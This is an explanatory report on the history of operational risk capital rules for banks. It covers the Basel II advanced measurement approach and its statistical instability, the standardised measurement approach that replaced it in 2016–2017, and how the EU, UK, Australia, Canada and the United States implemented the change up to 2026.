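Under infinite-mean models, Basel II's default of adding the capital for separate cells could also give too low a total. For two independent risks with the same Pareto tail, the extreme quantile of the combined loss is about 2^b times that of either risk alone. Adding the two figures gives a factor of 2, which is cautious if b is 0.65 and the true factor is about 1.6, but too low if b is 1.2 and the true factor is about 2.3. Degen and colleagues found that the sum could also be too low with a g-and-h distribution, which has a finite mean, at parameter values typical of banks.

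### Old lawsuits and other banks' losses

A larger database makes an estimate more precise only if its losses resemble those the bank might have next year. That became much harder to assume after the 2008 crisis. US regulators imposed $31.3 billion of fines and penalties on financial institutions in 2012, $43.4 billion in 2013 and $61.7 billion in 2014, according to Ames and colleagues. Five mortgage servicers also agreed to a single $25 billion settlement over their handling of home loans. Many of the largest mortgage cases went into the "clients, products and business practices" category and came to dominate the loss databases.

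The mortgage claims also broke the Poisson assumption that losses are independent and occur at a steady rate, because one widespread practice, poor underwriting before the crisis, led to many lawsuits. Dionne and Saissi Hassani (2016), in *Hidden Markov Regimes in Operational Loss Data*, examined 508 losses above $1 million at US banks from 2001 to 2010 and found that the industry switched between periods of normal and high losses. They estimated that ignoring this switching could increase capital by up to 30% over the period, while still leaving banks with too little when losses were high. The number of losses rose sharply in 2010, a year after the recession ended, perhaps because lawsuits take time.

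Because of this delay, capital could rise long after the conduct that caused the losses had stopped. Suppose a bank closes its subprime mortgage business in 2008 and settles the last big case in 2013. The bank can still be sued over old loans for some years, so dropping the losses from the model immediately would be wrong. But it makes no new subprime loans, and a model that keeps the losses at full weight calculates capital as if it did. Dutta and Perry could select data that matched each bank's current business. Banks using the AMA in the United States had much less freedom to do this, because their regulators distrusted expert adjustments to the data.

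Data on losses at other banks raised a similar problem. The largest industry pool, the Operational Riskdata eXchange, had 65 member firms in 20 countries and about 350,000 losses. To protect its members, it removed their names and any account of how each loss happened, leaving little more than the region, the business line and the type of event. A bank that had never helped to set LIBOR, the interest rate that several banks had manipulated, could have the resulting penalties in its data and be unable to identify them, let alone persuade a regulator to let it remove them. It was also unclear how to classify some losses. Ames and colleagues ask whether rigging LIBOR was internal fraud or a bad business practice. The choice mattered because a large loss might have no effect on capital in one cell of the grid and cause a huge increase in another.

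In 2016, Commerzbank told investors that its capital ratio had fallen partly because external databases had added new damage claims against other banks. GlobalCapital's opinion column *The madness of operational risk* objected that these claims might limit what Commerzbank could pay its shareholders and staff, even though it could do nothing about them however well it was managed. The column argued that supervisors should score the quality of a bank's operational management separately and base the capital ratio only on credit and market risk.

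Banks still needed outside data for the disasters missing from their own records. Before 1995, a bank that let a trader keep his own books might have had no losses from doing so. The collapse of Barings was relevant to that bank, but much less so to one that had always separated trading from bookkeeping. To use the loss sensibly, a modeller had to know how it happened, but the pooled data left that out.

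### What supervisors would accept

A bank's owners generally prefer a lower capital requirement, so a bank choosing between models that fit equally well has a reason to pick the one that gives the lowest figure. On the ridge that Ames and colleagues found, that choice could produce a figure of $500 million instead of $5 billion, and the supervisor could not use the data to show it was wrong. According to Degen and colleagues, regulators had hoped that freedom to choose would lead to healthy competition between banks' modelling teams. But competition improves models only if someone can tell which ones are better.

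The Basel Committee's 2008 review of how banks were using this freedom found wide differences in how AMA banks divided up their losses, which distributions they fitted and how they combined the four required inputs. In 2011 the Committee issued guidelines that set firmer expectations for data, modelling and governance but still let banks choose their own methods. By 2016, the range of practice made it difficult to compare banks' AMA capital, as Peters and colleagues acknowledged in a defence of internal models.

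National supervisors also disagreed about how much the models should rely on expert judgement. Scenarios and control factors depended on it, which made them the easiest inputs to manipulate. US regulators wanted models tied closely to recorded losses, and banks widely believed that these regulators would let scenarios and control factors raise required capital but never lower it. European regulators gave expert judgement a larger role. They allowed several large banks to hold less capital because they had insurance, while Ames and colleagues knew of no US bank that had done so.

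In mid-2014, operational risk made up 16% to 32% of risk-weighted assets at eight large US banks, with a median of 24%. At 16 European, Australian and Canadian banks, the average had risen from 9% in 2008 to 13% in 2012. Ames and two colleagues thought the gap was more likely to come from more conservative US-approved models than from US banks having twice the operational risk. But US banks also face much greater legal liability, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right. All three authors had connections to the industry, and one of them, Scott, took part under a consulting arrangement with State Street, the bank with the 32% share.

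Ames and colleagues also make an argument about incentives that does not depend on that comparison. After a large loss, banks across the industry usually tighten their controls. The loss enters their models at once and raises capital, but in the United States the better controls did little to lower it. They called this a "one-way capital regime, always up". The US regulators reasonably feared being gamed, but by guarding against it they took away much of the AMA's original purpose of rewarding banks for managing their risks well.

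### Could better statistics have narrowed the range?

Many modellers thought that these problems called for better methods and stricter rules, not for an end to internal models. Some proposed robust estimators, which limit how much any single loss can affect the result. Dutta and Perry had done something similar by fitting the g-and-h distribution to selected percentiles of the data, and small changes in the data then made little difference to their capital estimates. But in operational risk, an extreme observation, which statisticians in most fields can treat as probable noise, may be the most informative loss in the data set. A method that reduces its influence may produce a figure that is stable but too low.

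Pooling losses across banks was a more direct way to address the shortage of data. A hundred banks like the one in the example would have about 5,000 high-severity losses in five years, enough to reduce one standard error to about 10% of capital. Ames and colleagues proposed that regulators use industry-wide data to fix the shape of the tail for each type of event, while each bank estimated the scale and frequency of its own losses. Banks would no longer have had to estimate the parameter that caused most of the instability, but their models would have lost much of what distinguished them from one another. The proposal also assumed that all the banks share the same tail. Peters and colleagues objected to the same assumption in a standard formula for all banks, because banks of different sizes, in different countries and businesses, may face quite different losses.

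Another proposal was to estimate a less extreme quantile, such as 95%, and apply a multiplier set by regulators. Market risk rules already did something similar. In the example, this would replace the one-in-ten-thousand loss with a one-in-two-hundred loss, and an error of one standard error in σ would change the figure by a factor of 1.9 instead of 2.5, a useful but modest improvement. But the right multiplier depends on the same tail that banks could not estimate. Ames and colleagues accepted that the idea needed testing. They also suggested averaging several models and allowing scenarios, control factors and insurance to reduce capital as well as raise it.

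Tighter standards would probably have made banks' figures more alike, which would have helped supervisors compare them. Market risk, which has far better data, suggests how much the gap might have narrowed. When the Basel Committee asked 15 banks to calculate market risk capital for the same hypothetical portfolios, the highest figures were still two to three times the lowest. Earlier estimates for operational risk had differed by a factor of ten or twenty. But closer agreement would not have shown that the figures were right. If every bank had assumed the same tail for the loss distribution and it was too thin, they would all have had too little capital, and a decade of loss records might not have revealed it.

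Ames and colleagues suggested that the Federal Reserve use its large collection of operational loss data from annual stress tests to check whether models became stable once regulators fixed the tail or lowered the quantile. If the models remained unstable, the case for basing capital on them would be weaker still. In the meantime, the three wanted capital rules that were simpler, more standardised and less sensitive to the next large loss.

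## 2014 to 2017: the Basel Committee withdraws the AMA

The Basel Committee began its reform with the basic indicator and standardised approaches, the simpler methods that used gross income as a stand-in for risk. After the 2008 crisis, operational losses became larger and more frequent, but capital requirements under these methods stayed level or fell. This was partly because the formulas required less capital when a bank's income dropped in a recession, even if its exposure to fraud and lawsuits had grown.

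The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (October 2014) proposed a single formula to replace the simpler methods. A new measure of size, the business indicator, would replace gross income. The Committee also dropped the eight business lines, because it had found that operational risk depended on a bank's size but not significantly on its mix of business.

The Committee had needed models to write this formula, although banks would not need a model to use it. Peters and colleagues describe how the Committee took loss data from many banks, fitted four severity distributions, and used the single-loss approximation to estimate each bank's 99.9% quantile. It then ran a regression to find which accounting items best predicted those estimates. Pooling many banks evens out some of the random error in the estimates, but it doesn't remove an error they all share, such as a tail that is too thin.

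### From simplifying the AMA to removing it

The October proposal did not change the AMA. In November 2014, the Committee told G20 leaders that banks' capital ratios differed materially for reasons other than risk, and that this undermined confidence in the ratios. It was considering whether the AMA needed "considerable simplification", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Reports on measures to reduce risk weighted asset variability* (2014). It planned to finish this work by the end of 2015.

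Regulators then suggested several repairs, including a less extreme quantile and better use of scenarios, and most specialists expected changes of this kind. But in late 2015 the Committee's secretary general, Bill Coen, said in an interview for Risk.net's *Basel Committee to consult on scrapping op risk modelling* that the AMA "has not worked as intended" and that he expected the Committee to propose removing it. In January 2016 the central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Committee agreed to a consultation on removing the AMA, and the Committee published its proposal on 4 March.

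In the United States, the AMA requirements stayed in force for the time being, so large banks went on calculating a capital figure. But the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance Pertaining to the Issuance of the Basel Committee on Banking* (2016) said that the Fed's operational risk supervisors would concentrate on banks' risk management processes and on the elements of the AMA that mattered for safety and soundness.

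### What the Committee gave as its reasons

The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) said that the AMA had made risk-weighted assets more variable and eroded confidence in capital ratios. It blamed the AMA's "inherent complexity" and a lack of comparability, because banks modelled the risk in so many different ways. In a press release on the same day, the Basel Committee (2016) called modelling operational risk to set capital requirements "unduly complex" and said the AMA had left some banks with too little capital.

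The Committee's main complaint was that banks' figures could not be compared. Two banks with the same risk could report very different capital because they had chosen different methods. None of its criticisms amounted to saying that operational risk cannot be measured. Supervisors can make the figures comparable by requiring every bank to use the same method, which could even be a model. But if the risk cannot be measured at the 99.9% level, the figures may still be far from the truth.

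The evidence from the AMA years supported both complaints. Dutta and Perry got very different figures by changing the method, which is a problem of comparison. The ridge that Ames and colleagues found is a problem of measurement, and it would have remained even if every bank had used a lognormal distribution.

The Basel Committee (2016) reported that its overseers also discussed variable figures for credit and market risk at the January 2016 meeting, but kept internal models for those risks and tightened the conditions for using them. Comparability alone therefore does not explain why the Committee withdrew operational risk models. Supervisors can check market and credit risk models against results, which gives them some basis for deciding which models to allow. This is probably another reason for the different treatment, though the Committee did not put it that way.

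GlobalCapital's *Just scrap operational risk* argued that trying to measure what cannot be measured gives a false impression of safety, and that regulators who want more capital should simply ask for it. Risk.net's *Don't let the SMA kill op risk modelling* (2017) defended modelling, though it accepted that the 99.9% quantile was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to estimate. It blamed the AMA's vague rules and extreme standard. It considered US stress tests, in which banks estimate their losses in a bad but plausible economy, a more useful kind of model. Hinchliffe, in *The death of one thousand flowers or the AMA reborn?*, also thought that failures by regulators as well as banks had undermined the AMA.

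### The 2016 formula

The Committee named the AMA's replacement the standardised measurement approach (SMA). It would apply to every internationally active bank and combine the bank's size with its record of losses.

The business indicator measured a bank's size as a sum of three-year averages. It covered interest, lease and dividend income, fees and other services, and the results of trading and investment. For fees, a bank counted the larger of its income and its expenses. For trading, the bank ignored the sign of the result, so a loss of €300 million added as much to the indicator as a profit of the same size. If the requirement had been based on gross income, a trading loss would have reduced it.

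The Committee then applied rates to slices of the indicator, much as an income tax does:

| Slice of the business indicator | Rate |
|---|---|
| Up to €1 billion | 11% |
| €1 billion to €3 billion | 15% |
| €3 billion to €10 billion | 19% |
| €10 billion to €30 billion | 23% |
| Above €30 billion | 29% |

The result is the business indicator component, or BIC. A bank with an indicator of €2 billion has a BIC of €260 million (11% of the first billion plus 15% of the second). A bank with an indicator of €40 billion, twenty times as large, has a BIC of €9.24 billion, about 36 times as much.

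The bank's record of losses entered through a loss component, LC, based on averages over ten years:

LC = 7 × average annual losses
+ 7 × average annual losses from events above €10 million
+ 5 × average annual losses from events above €100 million

Each euro lost thus counted 7 times in a small event, 14 times in a €50 million event, and 19 times in a €500 million event. The extra weight was the formula's only allowance for a heavy tail. It also made the loss component jump when a loss crossed a threshold. A single loss of €99 million in ten years would add about €139 million to the component, while a loss of €101 million would add about €192 million.

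For banks with an indicator above €1 billion, capital K in millions of euros was

K = 110 + (BIC − 110) × ln(e − 1 + LC ÷ BIC)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. If the loss component equals the BIC, which the Committee took to be the industry average, the logarithm is 1 and capital equals the BIC. For the bank with a BIC of €260 million, capital would be €191 million with no losses, €307 million with a loss component twice the BIC, and €479 million with a loss component ten times the BIC. Because of the logarithm, capital rose less than proportionally with losses, even for banks with very bad loss records. For the smallest banks, past losses had no effect on capital.

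### How stable was it?

Peters and colleagues tested the formula on imaginary banks of three sizes. They held each bank's loss distributions fixed over 1,000 simulated years and kept the business indicator at €2 billion, so the capital requirement could change only through chance variation in losses. They reported that a bank's requirement could more than double from one year to the next, and that two banks with identical risks could therefore have requirements that differed by more than a factor of two.

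This result deserves some suspicion. In their plots, only the largest bank's capital reached twice its long-run average. That bank lost at least €769 million in an average year. Its average losses were almost three times its BIC because all three banks had the same business indicator. Other critics of the formula, discussed below, thought average losses above half the BIC should be rare.

The doubling is also hard to reproduce from Peters and colleagues' printed formula. With their milder settings, the largest bank's loss component averages about €8.3 billion, which gives capital of roughly €640 million. For that capital to double, the bank would have to suffer a single loss of about €300 billion, around twenty times its 99.9% quantile. The simulation may have used different settings from those they describe.

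Luck does change a bank's capital even when its risk hasn't changed, but the formula suggests a smaller effect. For their small bank, which loses an average of €15 million a year, one loss of €101 million would raise capital from about €229 million to €272 million, or by 19%, for ten years. That increase is awkward, but it is much smaller than the effect of re-estimating σ under the AMA, where an error of one standard error could multiply capital by 2.5.

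The formula was steadier largely because it depended so little on the tail. When σ rises from 2.5 to 2.8, the medium-sized bank's 99.9% quantile almost triples. With a business indicator of €2 billion and average losses for each case, its capital under the SMA rises by only 15%, from €391 million to €451 million. A supervisor who wants capital to follow the tail must accept large errors when banks estimate the tail from few losses, while keeping capital stable means ignoring much of the difference between the two cases, even if it is real.

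### How well did it tell banks apart?

*Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope, 2016) concentrated on this weakness. Mignola and Ugoccioni worked at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and Cope at Credit Suisse, so their employers had a stake in the rules, but the three wrote in their own names.

They compared two banks of the same size with the same average annual loss. Every loss is below €10 million at the first bank and above €100 million at the second, so the loss component is 7 times average annual losses at the first and 19 times at the second. This is the largest difference in loss profile that the formula can reflect, yet the second bank's capital is at most 50% higher. Under a model that estimates the 99.9% quantile, capital differed by a factor of about 33 between banks with almost as great a contrast in losses.

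The three then examined how much protection the SMA would provide. They constructed 54 cases from three sizes of bank and a range of loss records, and calculated for each the probability that a year's losses would stay below the SMA figure. The results ranged from about 99%, meaning losses would exceed the figure in one year in 100, to more than 99.9999%, or less than one year in a million.

In one pair of cases, both banks have a business indicator of €40 billion and the same loss component, so the formula requires each to hold €22.1 billion in capital. Most of the first bank's losses come from events below €10 million, and its 99.9% quantile, which is the capital the old standard required, is €12.5 billion. Most of the second bank's losses come from larger events, and its quantile is €65.0 billion. The formula therefore requires about 1.8 times as much capital as the old standard for the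 first bank and about a third as much for the second.

Many of the cases with poor coverage failed Mignola and colleagues' own test of realism, which required a minimum number of losses for a bank's size, so the low end of the range may describe few actual banks. The direction of the error is more worrying than its size. The formula tended to set capital too high for banks with many small losses and too low for banks with a few enormous ones, and operational risk capital exists mainly for the second group.

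Mignola and colleagues also compared how much the SMA and internal-model figures varied. They took 134 plausible combinations of loss frequency and severity and simulated a decade of losses 100 times for each. In each simulation, they drew a business indicator from the spread they had seen in a survey of 54 banks, calculated the SMA figure, and fitted an internal model to the losses. The SMA figures generally varied more, mainly because banks of quite different sizes can have similar losses.

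But the comparison favoured the internal model, because Mignola and colleagues fitted the same types of distribution, Poisson and lognormal, that had generated the simulated losses. A real bank doesn't know which distribution its losses follow. The coverage figures and the factor of 33 favour the internal model even more, because they use quantiles calculated from the simulation's true parameters. They compare the SMA with a perfect measurement, which no bank had.

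Mignola and colleagues largely conceded this. They wrote that banks did not have enough data to estimate the one-in-a-thousand-year loss "with any degree of precision", and that the choice of that standard had practically guaranteed unstable figures. They wanted supervisors to keep internal models but set a more attainable standard, add industry benchmarks and permit fewer methods. Their experiments make a good case that the SMA measured risk poorly, but they don't show that a bank's own model would have done better in practice.

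### Would either method make a bank more careful?

The SMA kept only one of the AMA's four inputs, the bank's internal losses. Mignola and colleagues imagined two similar banks that discover the same weakness. One spends heavily to fix it and the other does nothing, but the SMA would give both similar capital requirements for years. Under the AMA, the first bank could argue for a lower requirement, although US banks had found that regulators rarely accepted such arguments.

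Using past losses could also create bad incentives. Risk.net's *Weighing criticism of the SMA reveals a lack of balance* (2016) reported concerns that a bank would hold capital for businesses it had already closed, while a bank with a clean record could expand into riskier areas without holding extra capital for the added risk. A bank might also record an operational loss as a credit loss to keep it out of the formula.

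In *Rethinking Operational Risk Capital Requirements*, a 2016 Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Peter Sands, Gordon Liao and Yueran Ma doubted that the old method had been any better. Sands had run Standard Chartered, a large British bank, until 2015 and still owned some of its shares. Liao and Ma were doctoral students in economics. The three estimated that the 30 most important global banks had about $411 billion of equity tied to operational risk, and argued that this equity did little to change how managers behaved.

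They argue that a bank takes credit and market risk to earn a return, so it allocates capital to each loan or trade and asks whether the return is worth it. No bank takes on the risk of a rogue trader to earn a return. In their account, managers treat operational risk capital as a tax, because they seldom know which activity produced it and can do little to reduce it.

The largest losses were also poor predictors of future losses. In a public database of 3,250 events, the 250 largest accounted for 85% of the money lost, and regulatory penalties and settlements made up 76% of those 250. The median gap between the start of the misconduct and the settlement was six years. By then the bank and its competitors had often stopped selling the product. Sands and colleagues thought a bank's presence in a market where another bank had just been penalised was a better warning sign than its own loss history.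 A formula based on each bank's own losses would not take that presence into account.

They also argued that the capital was "dead", because a bank could not use it to absorb a loss without breaching its capital ratio. Suppose a bank must have capital of at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets, and has €10 billion of capital against €100 billion of those assets. A fine of €1 billion leaves it with €9 billion, so it must raise another €1 billion or cut its risk-weighted assets to €90 billion, most likely by lending less. Under the SMA, the fine would also enter the loss component and raise the requirement. The argument applies only to a bank that survives, because capital still protects depositors and the public if the bank fails.

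Sands and colleagues proposed to take operational risk out of risk-weighted assets and require a separate buffer, set as an amount of money. One part would depend on the bank's size, and another on models for the types of loss that have enough data, such as card fraud. The regulator would set the rest after judging the bank's risks and controls. A bank could draw on the buffer after a large loss and rebuild it under an agreed plan.

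This would give a bank a reason to improve its controls, if the regulator could recognise the improvement. It would also make the requirement depend more on examiners' judgement, and so make it less consistent. Sands and colleagues pointed out that regulators of aviation, shipping, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power tend not to use capital requirements for operational failures, and rely more on standards, reporting, inspection and accountability.

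*Don't let the SMA kill op risk modelling* replied that banks need both capital and good management, because even a well-run bank can suffer a large loss and no amount of capital will save a reckless one. That is a reason to keep some capital for operational risk, but it doesn't answer the complaint that neither formula rewarded good management.

### The argument over who would pay

The reform was held up mostly by a dispute over the level of capital. The Committee's chairman, Stefan Ingves, had said in March 2016 that the effect would be "relatively neutral" for most banks. But a survey by ORX, the Operational Riskdata eXchange, found that the SMA would raise operational risk capital by 63.5% at the median European bank, compared with 24.6% in Canada, 8.9% in Australia and 2.9% in the United States. The British Bankers' Association agreed that the framework needed revision, but two international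 industry groups, the IIF and GFMA, objected to the large effect on total capital.

The differences arose partly because US regulators had already pushed up their banks' AMA figures, so a common formula changed little there. Risk.net's *Op risk capital fight a limp political thriller* (2017) reported that the Committee's members were split about evenly over the AMA, with France and Germany among its supporters. An unnamed source at one regulator told Risk.net that the Americans had been "very keen" on removing models, and Federal Reserve economists had done the SMA's first calibration. US banks disliked the AMA too, because they thought national regulators had used its flexibility to give them higher capital requirements than their European rivals.

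In January 2017, the Committee's overseers postponed their decision because the calibration needed more time. Risk.net obtained a letter dated 19 May in which Ingves proposed much lower rates for large banks and letting each country leave past losses out of the calculation (*Revised SMA could allow banks to ignore past op risk losses*, 2017). Evan Sekeris, a partner at Oliver Wyman, said negotiators were choosing rates to reproduce the figures banks already had. If he was right, the new formula was calibrated partly to the AMA results that the Committee had judged unreliable.

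### What the December 2017 standard changed

The Basel Committee abolished the AMA in its final standard, which it published on 7 December 2017 as part of *Basel III*. The final formula kept the business indicator and a multiplier for past losses but lowered the top rate from 29% to 18%. The lower rate addressed much of the objection to higher capital requirements.

PwC's *Operational risk* (2018) lists several other fixes the Committee made. It removed the extra weights for losses above €10 million and €100 million, which eliminated the cliffs. It let banks deduct recoveries, such as insurance payments, from their losses, and it reduced the effect of a bad loss record. With a supervisor's approval, a bank could exclude losses no longer relevant to its business, though the Committee expected this to be rare.

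Removing the size weights worsened the problem that Mignola and colleagues had found. Their two extreme banks, one with only small losses and the other with only huge ones, would have had requirements up to 50% apart under the 2016 proposal. Under the final formula, they would have the same requirement, because only the average annual loss counts. The formula still ignored controls and scenarios, so if a bank fixed a weakness, its requirement would not fall until lower losses entered its ten-year record. The capital also remained in the ratio, where Sands and colleagues had called it dead.

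The final text also confirmed the option in Ingves's letter. A national supervisor could set the multiplier for past losses to 1 for all its banks, so that their requirements depended only on size. The Institute of Operational Risk, a professional body, said this would turn the framework into a tax that grows with a bank's size. The option also made banks' requirements harder to compare, though the Committee had given up internal models to make them comparable. Two banks with the same income and losses could now have different requirements because they were in different countries.

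## 2017 to 2026: a size-based formula replaces the models, country by country

The December 2017 standard let each country decide when to drop the AMA and whether a bank's own losses should still affect its capital. Australia's decisions on both were in force by January 2023. US rules still included the AMA in early December 2026, nearly nine years after the Basel Committee abolished it.

### The final formula

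Under the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, a bank works out its business indicator from three-year averages of items in its accounts. It adds up:

- net interest income, up to a cap of 2.25% of its interest-earning assets, plus dividends
- fee income or fee expenses, whichever is larger
- other operating income or other operating expenses, whichever is larger
- the results of its trading book and of its banking book (what it does not hold for trading), counting losses as if they were profits

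Suppose a bank has €600 billion of interest-earning assets and net interest income of €12 billion, which is below the cap of €13.5 billion. It receives €0.5 billion in dividends and €5 billion in fees, and pays €2 billion in fees. Its other operating expenses are €0.8 billion and its other operating income €0.5 billion. It loses €1.2 billion on trading and gains €0.5 billion on its banking book. Its business indicator, in billions of euros, is

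12 + 0.5 + 5 + 0.8 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 20

The rates are 12% on the first €1 billion, 15% on the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% on anything above that. The bank's business indicator component (BIC) is therefore

0.12 × 1 + 0.15 × 19 = €2.97 billion

For a bank with an indicator of €40 billion, the final rates give a BIC of €6.27 billion, about a third less than the €9.24 billion under the 2016 proposal.

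The bank then multiplies its BIC by the internal loss multiplier:

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (LC ÷ BIC)^0.8)

The loss component, LC, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over ten years. The multiplier is 1 when the LC equals the BIC, which for the example bank happens when losses average €198 million a year.

| Average annual losses | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | €1.61 billion |
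| €100 million | 0.83 | €2.47 billion |
| €198 million | 1.00 | €2.97 billion |
| €300 million | 1.14 | €3.37 billion |
| €1 billion | 1.68 | €4.99 billion |

A tenfold rise in losses, from €100 million to €1 billion a year, only doubles the capital requirement. The final formula is even less sensitive to the tail than the 2016 version. For the medium-sized bank that Peters and colleagues simulated, with an indicator of €2 billion, raising σ from 2.5 to 2.8 almost triples the 99.9% quantile but increases capital under the final formula by only 9%, from €516 million to €563 million.

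The multiplier depends on honest and complete loss records. A bank whose records fall short of the Basel Committee's standards must hold capital equal to at least its full BIC, and its supervisor can impose a multiplier above 1. Without this supervisory power, a bank with heavy losses could lower its requirement by keeping bad records.

The formula has no severity distribution, but banks and supervisors can still disagree about what belongs in each line of the accounts. In March 2026 the Committee had to issue a technical amendment on how to treat rental income from investment properties in the business indicator, according to A&O Shearman's *BCBS finalises technical amendment to Basel framework* (2026). Such disputes are easier to settle than disputes over σ, because both sides can see the rental income in the accounts.

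### Which countries ignore past losses

ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* records that Australia used the option to fix the multiplier at 1 for all its banks and that Canada did not. The EU also left past losses out of the formula when it revised its Capital Requirements Regulation, and so did the UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA).

| Jurisdiction | Start of the new rules | Do past losses change the multiplier? |
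|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1 January 2023 | No |
| Canada | 1 February 2023 | Yes |
| European Union | 1 January 2025 | No |
| United Kingdom | 1 January 2027 | No |
| United States | No date yet | No, under the 2026 proposal |

In the regulation's preamble, EU legislators justified not applying the multiplier by saying this would treat banks equally across member states and simplify the calculation. The first reason is weak on its own, because applying the multiplier in every member state would also have treated banks equally. Simplicity is the better reason, because when the formula ignores past losses, a bank doesn't need ten years of audited loss data to calculate its capital requirement, and its supervisor doesn't need to decide which old losses still matter.

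Fixing the multiplier at 1 lowers capital requirements for banks with bad loss records and raises them for banks with good ones. Suppose two banks each have the example's business indicator of €20 billion, but one loses €100 million a year and the other €300 million. If the multiplier varies with losses, the second bank needs 36% more capital than the first. If it is fixed at 1, both need €2.97 billion, which is €0.5 billion more for the first bank and €0.4 billion less for the second.

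This nearly cuts the link between a bank's losses and its capital requirement. A weak link remains because the business indicator counts fines, settlements and other operational losses as "other operating expenses". Suppose the example bank has been losing €200 million a year and then pays a €1 billion fine. The fine raises its ten-year average loss to €300 million, which would add about €390 million to its capital requirement for ten years through the multiplier alone. With the multiplier at 1, the fine adds €333 million to the three-year average of other operating expenses and, at a rate of 15%, €50 million to the requirement for three years. A bank avoids even this increase if its other operating income still exceeds its other operating expenses after the fine, because only the larger of the two counts.

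Investors can still see the losses. According to a BIS summary, banks with an indicator above €1 billion must publish their annual losses for each of the ten years. The Basel text keeps these disclosure rules in place even where a supervisor has fixed the multiplier.

### Do past losses predict future ones?

When the multiplier is fixed at 1, a bank's past losses don't affect its capital requirement. This discards useful information if past losses help predict future ones. Filippo Curti and Marco Migueis, two Federal Reserve economists, tested whether they do in *Predicting Operational Loss Exposure Using Past Losses* (2016), using the loss records of large US banks. They used quantile regression, which can estimate how the worst outcomes, and not just the average, change with another variable. They found that past losses did help predict a bank's exposure to large losses, and that the best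 predictors were measures of how often the bank had losses.

*The Information Value of Past Losses in Operational Risk* (2023) found that a bank's past losses were informative about its future losses, even after controlling for a wide range of financial characteristics. The paper's explanation is that past losses reflect things that are hard to measure, such as the quality of a bank's controls and its appetite for risk. If so, a formula based on size alone discards information that supervisors have few other ways to quantify.

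These results are compatible with Sands and colleagues' finding that the largest losses were poor predictors of future losses. A bank that makes many small mistakes every month probably has weak controls and will probably still have them next year. A huge penalty for a discontinued product is less likely to recur.

The loss component depends on the total amount a bank has lost, regardless of the number of losses. One loss of €1 billion has the same effect as 10,000 losses of €100,000, so a few large losses can outweigh the more informative record of small ones. A multiplier based on the number of losses might predict better, but banks could manipulate it more easily, since they can often choose whether to record a failure as one event or several. The research therefore supports using past losses in some form, but gives weaker support to the particular multiplier in the 2017 standard.

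### The US proposal of 2023

US regulators first tried to adopt the standard in July 2023, when they proposed applying a new "expanded risk-based approach", including the operational risk formula, to banks with $100 billion or more in assets. According to an FDIC staff memo (2023), each bank's minimum would have been the higher of the requirements under the new approach and under the generally applicable rule. The proposal kept the internal loss multiplier but did not let it fall below 1, so past losses could raise a bank's capital requirement but never lower it. Banks had made a similar complaint about the American version of the AMA.

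The agencies were divided from the start, with the Federal Reserve's board approving the proposal by 4 votes to 2 and the FDIC's by 3 to 2, according to regreport.info's *Banking agencies propose stricter capital requirements, seek comments by Nov. 30* (2023). Travis Hill, then the FDIC's vice chairman and one of the dissenters, doubted that a supposedly risk-sensitive charge for operational risk was "actually sensitive to the underlying risk".

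Banks campaigned hard against the package, complaining among other things that it double-counted operational risk. The Federal Reserve's annual stress test already estimates operational losses and raises capital requirements accordingly. Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies' Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), a law firm's review of the later proposals, reports that critics said the agencies had ignored this overlap. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, outlined a milder version without the loss multiplier, but the agencies never issued it. National Mortgage News' *Banks 'fairly, but not totally' satisfied with Basel rule* attributes the failure to strong opposition from the banking industry and its allies.

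So the AMA stayed in force in the United States by default, but by then it had little influence on how much capital banks needed. US banks in Categories I and II, the regulatory categories with the strictest rules, calculate two capital ratios. One uses the "advanced approaches", which include the AMA, and the other uses a simpler standardised approach. The lower ratio constrains them. In the agencies' estimates for June 2025, which Debevoise reproduces, the AMA accounted for $1,745 billion of the risk-weighted assets of the nine bank holding companies in these categories, or 24% of their total under the advanced approaches. Ames and colleagues found the same median share at eight large US banks in 2014.

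But the advanced approaches required $764 billion of common equity in total, and the standardised approach required $858 billion. Each bank had to meet the stricter of its two requirements, which brought the total to $860 billion. The AMA can therefore have affected the requirement at very few of the nine banks. The others still had to maintain their models, collect the data and have the results validated.

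### The proposal of March 2026

On 19 March 2026 the three agencies withdrew the 2023 proposal and issued a new one, which Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes as a second full attempt. The new proposal would remove the advanced approaches and replace the two ratios with one. The operational risk charge would depend on a bank's "business volume", according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026).

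The charge resembles the Basel formula, but Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026) identifies several differences. The charge has no internal loss multiplier. A bank could subtract its expenses from its income outside lending, whereas the Basel formula takes the larger of the two. The agencies would also count only 30% of the net income from investment management, investment services and some treasury services, because these businesses have had lower operational losses. The calculation would include a bank's total operational losses, so the charge would again depend slightly on the bank's own record.

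That discount for fee businesses partly brings back the distinction between business lines that the Committee had dropped in 2014. It also relies on past losses, but those of a whole type of business rather than the individual bank, so an unusually careless investment manager would get the same discount as a careful one.

Whether the new charge is higher or lower than the old one depends on the comparison. In billions of dollars, the agencies estimate for the nine holding companies:

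| | Under the AMA | Under the rules that actually constrain banks | Under the 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets for operational risk | 1,745 | not given | 927 |
| Common equity required for operational risk | 180 | 113 | 130 |

Risk-weighted assets for operational risk would be 47% lower than under the AMA. But the common equity that banks need for this risk would rise by about 15%, because most of them were not bound by the AMA figure. Most of the $113 billion comes through the stress test, since the standardised approach has no operational risk term. The 2026 column also includes planned changes to the stress test and to the surcharge on the largest banks. With those changes, total common equity requirements would fall by 4.8%.

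The new charge would make up about 12% of the nine firms' risk-weighted assets. The Basel Committee chose the same percentage in 2001 as operational risk's share of minimum capital, though the agencies did not aim to match it. After a quarter of a century of data collection and modelling, the amount of capital for operational risk is still largely a policy choice.

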